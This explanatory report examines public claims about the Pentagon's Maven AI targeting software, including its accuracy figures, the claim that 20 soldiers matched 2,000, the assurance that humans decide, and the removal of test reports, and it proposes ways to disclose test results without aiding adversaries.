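| Operator to commander | "90% accurate, and analysts check every flag" | The snow, and the false alarms that analysts passed |
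| Commander to defence secretary | "90% accurate at finding targets" | The task: the test covered trucks, not whether anyone could lawfully attack them |
| Secretary to legislature | "Proven accuracy, with humans in control" | The number, the version and the date |
| Legislator to public | "The AI gets it right and a person always checks" | Anything a reader could verify |

Test results can lose important details as they are passed along, even if nobody lies. A commander with one slide for each of a dozen systems must leave something out, but a unit about to deploy in winter needs the snow result more than the average. The margin of error is the first detail to be left out, though with only 220 flags, the true share of correct ones could be anywhere from about 66 to 78 per cent. Reassuring words can also change how people use a system. West Point cadets switched to an adviser's recommendation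 more often after researchers described the adviser as well tested.

### The claim that 20 people matched 2,000

The best-known public claim about Maven is that 20 soldiers now manage a workload that took more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq (Republic World, *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System*).

The claim goes back to Probasco's 2024 paper on how the XVIII Airborne Corps helped develop the software. Probasco wrote that the corps had "demonstrated an ability to match the performance" of a targeting cell from 2003. That cell handled time-critical targets, which a force has to strike quickly. It had more than 2,000 staff, while the corps' cell had roughly 20.

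Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, watched one development exercise in June 2023 and received data from the corps. However, the paper cites no source for its comparison of the two cells, doesn't define "performance", and doesn't give the number of targets, the time per target or the error rate for either cell. Probasco later calls the achievement "efficiency", so the comparison probably concerns speed or output, and there is no public evidence that anyone compared accuracy.

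The conditions also differed. The 2003 cell worked in a war, while the corps demonstrated Maven in exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. The two staff numbers may not cover the same jobs. For example, company engineers worked beside the soldiers in the exercises, and Probasco doesn't explain whether the 20 include them.

Accounts of the result soon left out these limits. CSET (2024), which published the paper, described the corps in a blurb as targeting "just as efficiently as the best unit in recent American history", without mentioning exercises. In May 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran part of the Maven programme, made a stronger claim but gave no new measurements. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said the team had managed to "match and even exceed"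 the older cell. By July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco were writing that 20 people in 2022 had accomplished work that required 2,000 in 2003. Their source was the 2024 paper, whose research began in 2023.

A large reduction in staff is plausible. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that was true of all 2,000 people, software that did all the gathering would still leave work for 60. This crude estimate suggests that a reduction of roughly this size is possible, but it does not show that the remaining people made equally good decisions.

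People in the corps had doubts about quality. Probasco reports that operators switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling. The corps' deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. Accounts that repeat the claim about 20 people usually omit both details.

A related claim about Maven was first reported as a hope and later as a fact. Probasco wrote in 2024 that Army leaders hoped units could use Maven to make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour, and Whitworth described this in 2025 as a goal. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) cited Whitworth's speech but reported that Maven can already do it. Critics of the software can exaggerate its abilities, just as its supporters can. If a cell of 20 people did make 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision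 would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's time.

Whitworth told the same audience that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. He then said the best measure of the year's progress was how quickly the models produce a result, and reported that their delays had fallen by 80 per cent. Speed is useful to analysts, but a faster model can still mislabel farmers as fighters just as often.

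### The assurance that humans decide

On 11 March 2026, eleven days after the strike on the school in Minab, the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, posted an assurance that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco). He added that AI can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds.

The assurance rules out only a machine that fires on its own decision. It would still be true if an officer approved every recommendation after a glance, or if software had chosen all the options on the screen. Cooper didn't specify which processes now take seconds. Officers may have more time to think if these are searches for images, but they have less if the processes include reviewing the evidence.

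A more informative assurance would give the number of recommendations in a month, how many of them reviewers rejected or sent back, and how long a typical review took. It would also give the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, because a low rejection rate alone proves little. These figures would not reveal any targets. But the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when reporters asked how Maven had performed in the Iran war (Al-Monitor, 2026).

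### What official testers and auditors have published

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) sent Congress its latest annual report in March 2026. The report's lists of department-wide and Army programmes have no entry for Maven, but its introduction calls for better ways to test AI and to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, which can often be measured only with surveys. Surveys can show whether reviewers feel overloaded, but not how many wrong targets they approved.

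Maven may have been tested despite the missing entry. The programme hired MORSE Corporation to test the software continuously during development. NGA had also accredited two AI models by May 2025, one for its part of Maven, using a "model card", a standard document describing a model. Whitworth announced the accreditation without giving any results. The Pentagon decided to make Maven Smart System a formal acquisition programme only in March 2026, after the period the annual report covers. The next report will therefore be better evidence of whether independent testers examine it.

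Auditors have mostly examined management. According to CSIS, the GAO found in April 2025 that the Pentagon lacked a framework for its wider effort to connect command systems and had limited awareness of lessons from its experiments. Maven is now a core component of that effort. In 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general evaluated how Project Maven managed contracts, approved of the management, and asked for better documentation. No official tester or auditor appears to have published an error rate for Maven in 2025 or 2026.

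The public now has less access even to the general reports. On 30 July 2026 the test office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO, a group that monitors the US government. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. POGO points out that one law requires an unclassified annual report and another requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website. The files were still online on 17 August for anyone who knew the addresses.

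The office's list of the programmes it oversees also became harder to access. In May, DOT&E's *Publications* page had a public version of the list, but by August it linked only to a version that requires a military access card. The list is the simplest way to find out whether independent testers cover a particular decision-support system.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected to the removal in a letter on 12 August, which Warren's office published. They asked what analysis had led to it and when the reports would return, and set a deadline of 26 August. On 31 August, Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) still described the lawmakers as demanding answers.

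Without the original documents, people have to rely on conflicting summaries. The letter states that the oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173. POGO reported a drop from 251 to 152. Breaking Defense reported that the list had 173 programmes in May 2025 and the office then removed 90, which would leave 83. The letter is probably closest to the audit, since 265 minus 90 is about 173. Breaking Defense may have mistaken the final number for the starting one.

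### The demands for the Minab findings

More than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, asked the Pentagon on 13 July to release its findings on the Minab school strike within a week. They wanted an unclassified account, a briefing for Congress and a plan to prevent similar mistakes, Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was "ongoing". Cooper had told Congress in May that it was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base.

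By early July the military had also not ordered the third stage of damage assessment, the full intelligence review that the Defense Intelligence Agency usually does. Analysts had finished the first two stages within a week of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post, which summarised CNN's reporting. One source said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. An official said investigators needed to look further into the causes because the mistakes went back years.

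Another source gave a political reason for the delay, saying the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened in 2025. That year, a third-stage assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" them, and the agency's director later lost his job. This is anonymous testimony about motives, so it is weaker evidence than the delay itself.

The official reasons justify some caution. Investigators may not want witnesses to read one another's accounts, and a hasty report could blame the wrong people. But these reasons don't explain why Central Command restricted the interview findings to a few officers while other commanders, who might have learned from them, were still launching strikes. They also don't rule out an interim account of the basic facts. Such an account would have been useful on 24 June, when Trump said he had seen nothing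 to suggest the missile was American. Military investigators had found more than three months earlier that US forces were probably responsible.

### Secrecy and the double black box

The best argument for keeping test results secret is that an enemy can exploit a published weakness. If a test report shows that a detector misses trucks under a certain kind of netting, the enemy can hide its trucks under that netting. Probasco similarly left out details of Maven Smart System because the US military still uses it.

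Test results that look harmless separately can also be dangerous when combined. According to OECD's *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* (2026), an automated summary of news reports, the Pentagon feared that adversaries would use AI to combine unclassified test data into detailed profiles of weapons' weaknesses. This is plausible, since the reports covered both the performance and the maintenance problems of major weapons. But removing links to reports that had been public for up to 25 years offers little protection, because any serious adversary could already have copied them. The argument for withholding future reports is stronger, because adversaries don't yet have copies.

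Secrecy is a particular problem when the software is hard to understand. Deeks, in *Predicting Enemies*, a 2018 law review article, calls this combination the "double black box". Outsiders already struggle to oversee or challenge a secret military operation. If the operation relies on an algorithm whose predictions are hard to explain, even someone with access to it may not be able to tell why it went wrong.

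A military spokesperson first told Airwars there was "no indication" that anyone had used AI in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq, but later admitted that the military couldn't tell whether AI had contributed. The military itself apparently lacked the information, so secrecy was not the only problem. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the targeting technology.

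Deeks recommends that the military be open about how, when and why it uses predictive algorithms, and on what legal basis, but does not ask it to publish everything. Deeks argues that this openness would improve decisions and increase public support. Better decisions are likely, because staff who have to explain a system have a reason to examine it. The effect on public support depends on the results. A force may lose support by being open about an unreliable system, so it is least likely to volunteer this information when the public most needs it.

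### Disclosing results without helping an enemy

A classified briefing lets legislators see exact figures and ask questions. The GAO briefed committee staff on its audit of the test office in May 2026, before publishing the report in June. But legislators can't repeat classified figures in public, and officials who prepare a briefing can choose which results to show.

Auditors with security clearances can avoid that second problem if they have the right to pick the cases. They could replay a random sample of past recommendations, check the answers and publish only whether the system met its required standard. They would also need secure rooms, and the Pentagon's testers now have less secure space than before.

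A third method is to publish how testers worked but withhold sensitive figures. The table is a suggestion based on how much each kind of information would help an enemy.

| Information | Use to an enemy | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested the system, when, and on how many cases | Little | Everyone |
| Whether testers counted misses, false alarms and reviewers' mistakes | Little | Everyone |
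| How many recommendations reviewers rejected in a year | Little | Everyone |
| Overall error rates | Some | Everyone in broad bands, such as "10 to 20 per cent"; auditors and cleared legislators exactly |
| Which weather or camouflage defeats the system | Great | Operators, commanders, auditors and cleared legislators |

The Pentagon has limited access to its test reports before without ending it. After the attacks of September 2001, it temporarily took the reports offline but gave journalists paper copies, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*. Releasing the reports on paper would also slow down an adversary who wanted to feed them to an AI, but only until the adversary scanned them.

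### Rewriting "the system is 90% accurate"

An official first has to name the task. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the military now uses Maven for logistics, supply chains and budget data as well as targeting, so no single percentage could describe it. For the hypothetical truck detector, the official could say:

> "In May 2026 we tested version 4 of this software on 1,000 satellite images from the region, 200 of which showed military trucks. It missed 40 of the 200, and 60 of its 220 alerts were false. Analysts then checked the alerts and removed 36 false ones, but also 8 correct ones. About one in seven of the remaining alerts was still false. In snow, the software correctly classified only 55 of every 100 images. We did not test whether the trucks were lawful targets."

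This takes well under a minute to read aloud. A legislator could ask why analysts passed 24 false alerts, or whether the force plans to use the software in winter. The date matters because the developer may have replaced version 4 since then.

The share of images that show trucks also affects the results. One in five test images showed a truck, but in quiet countryside only one in a hundred might. In 1,000 such images, the software would find about 8 of the 10 with trucks and raise about 74 false alerts, so the official should recalculate the test's figures before quoting them for that search.

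If the snow result is secret, the official can replace that sentence with "Accuracy falls in some weather, and the committee has the figures in a classified annex." The public would then know that the weakness exists and who can check it, but an enemy would still have to work out which weather causes it.
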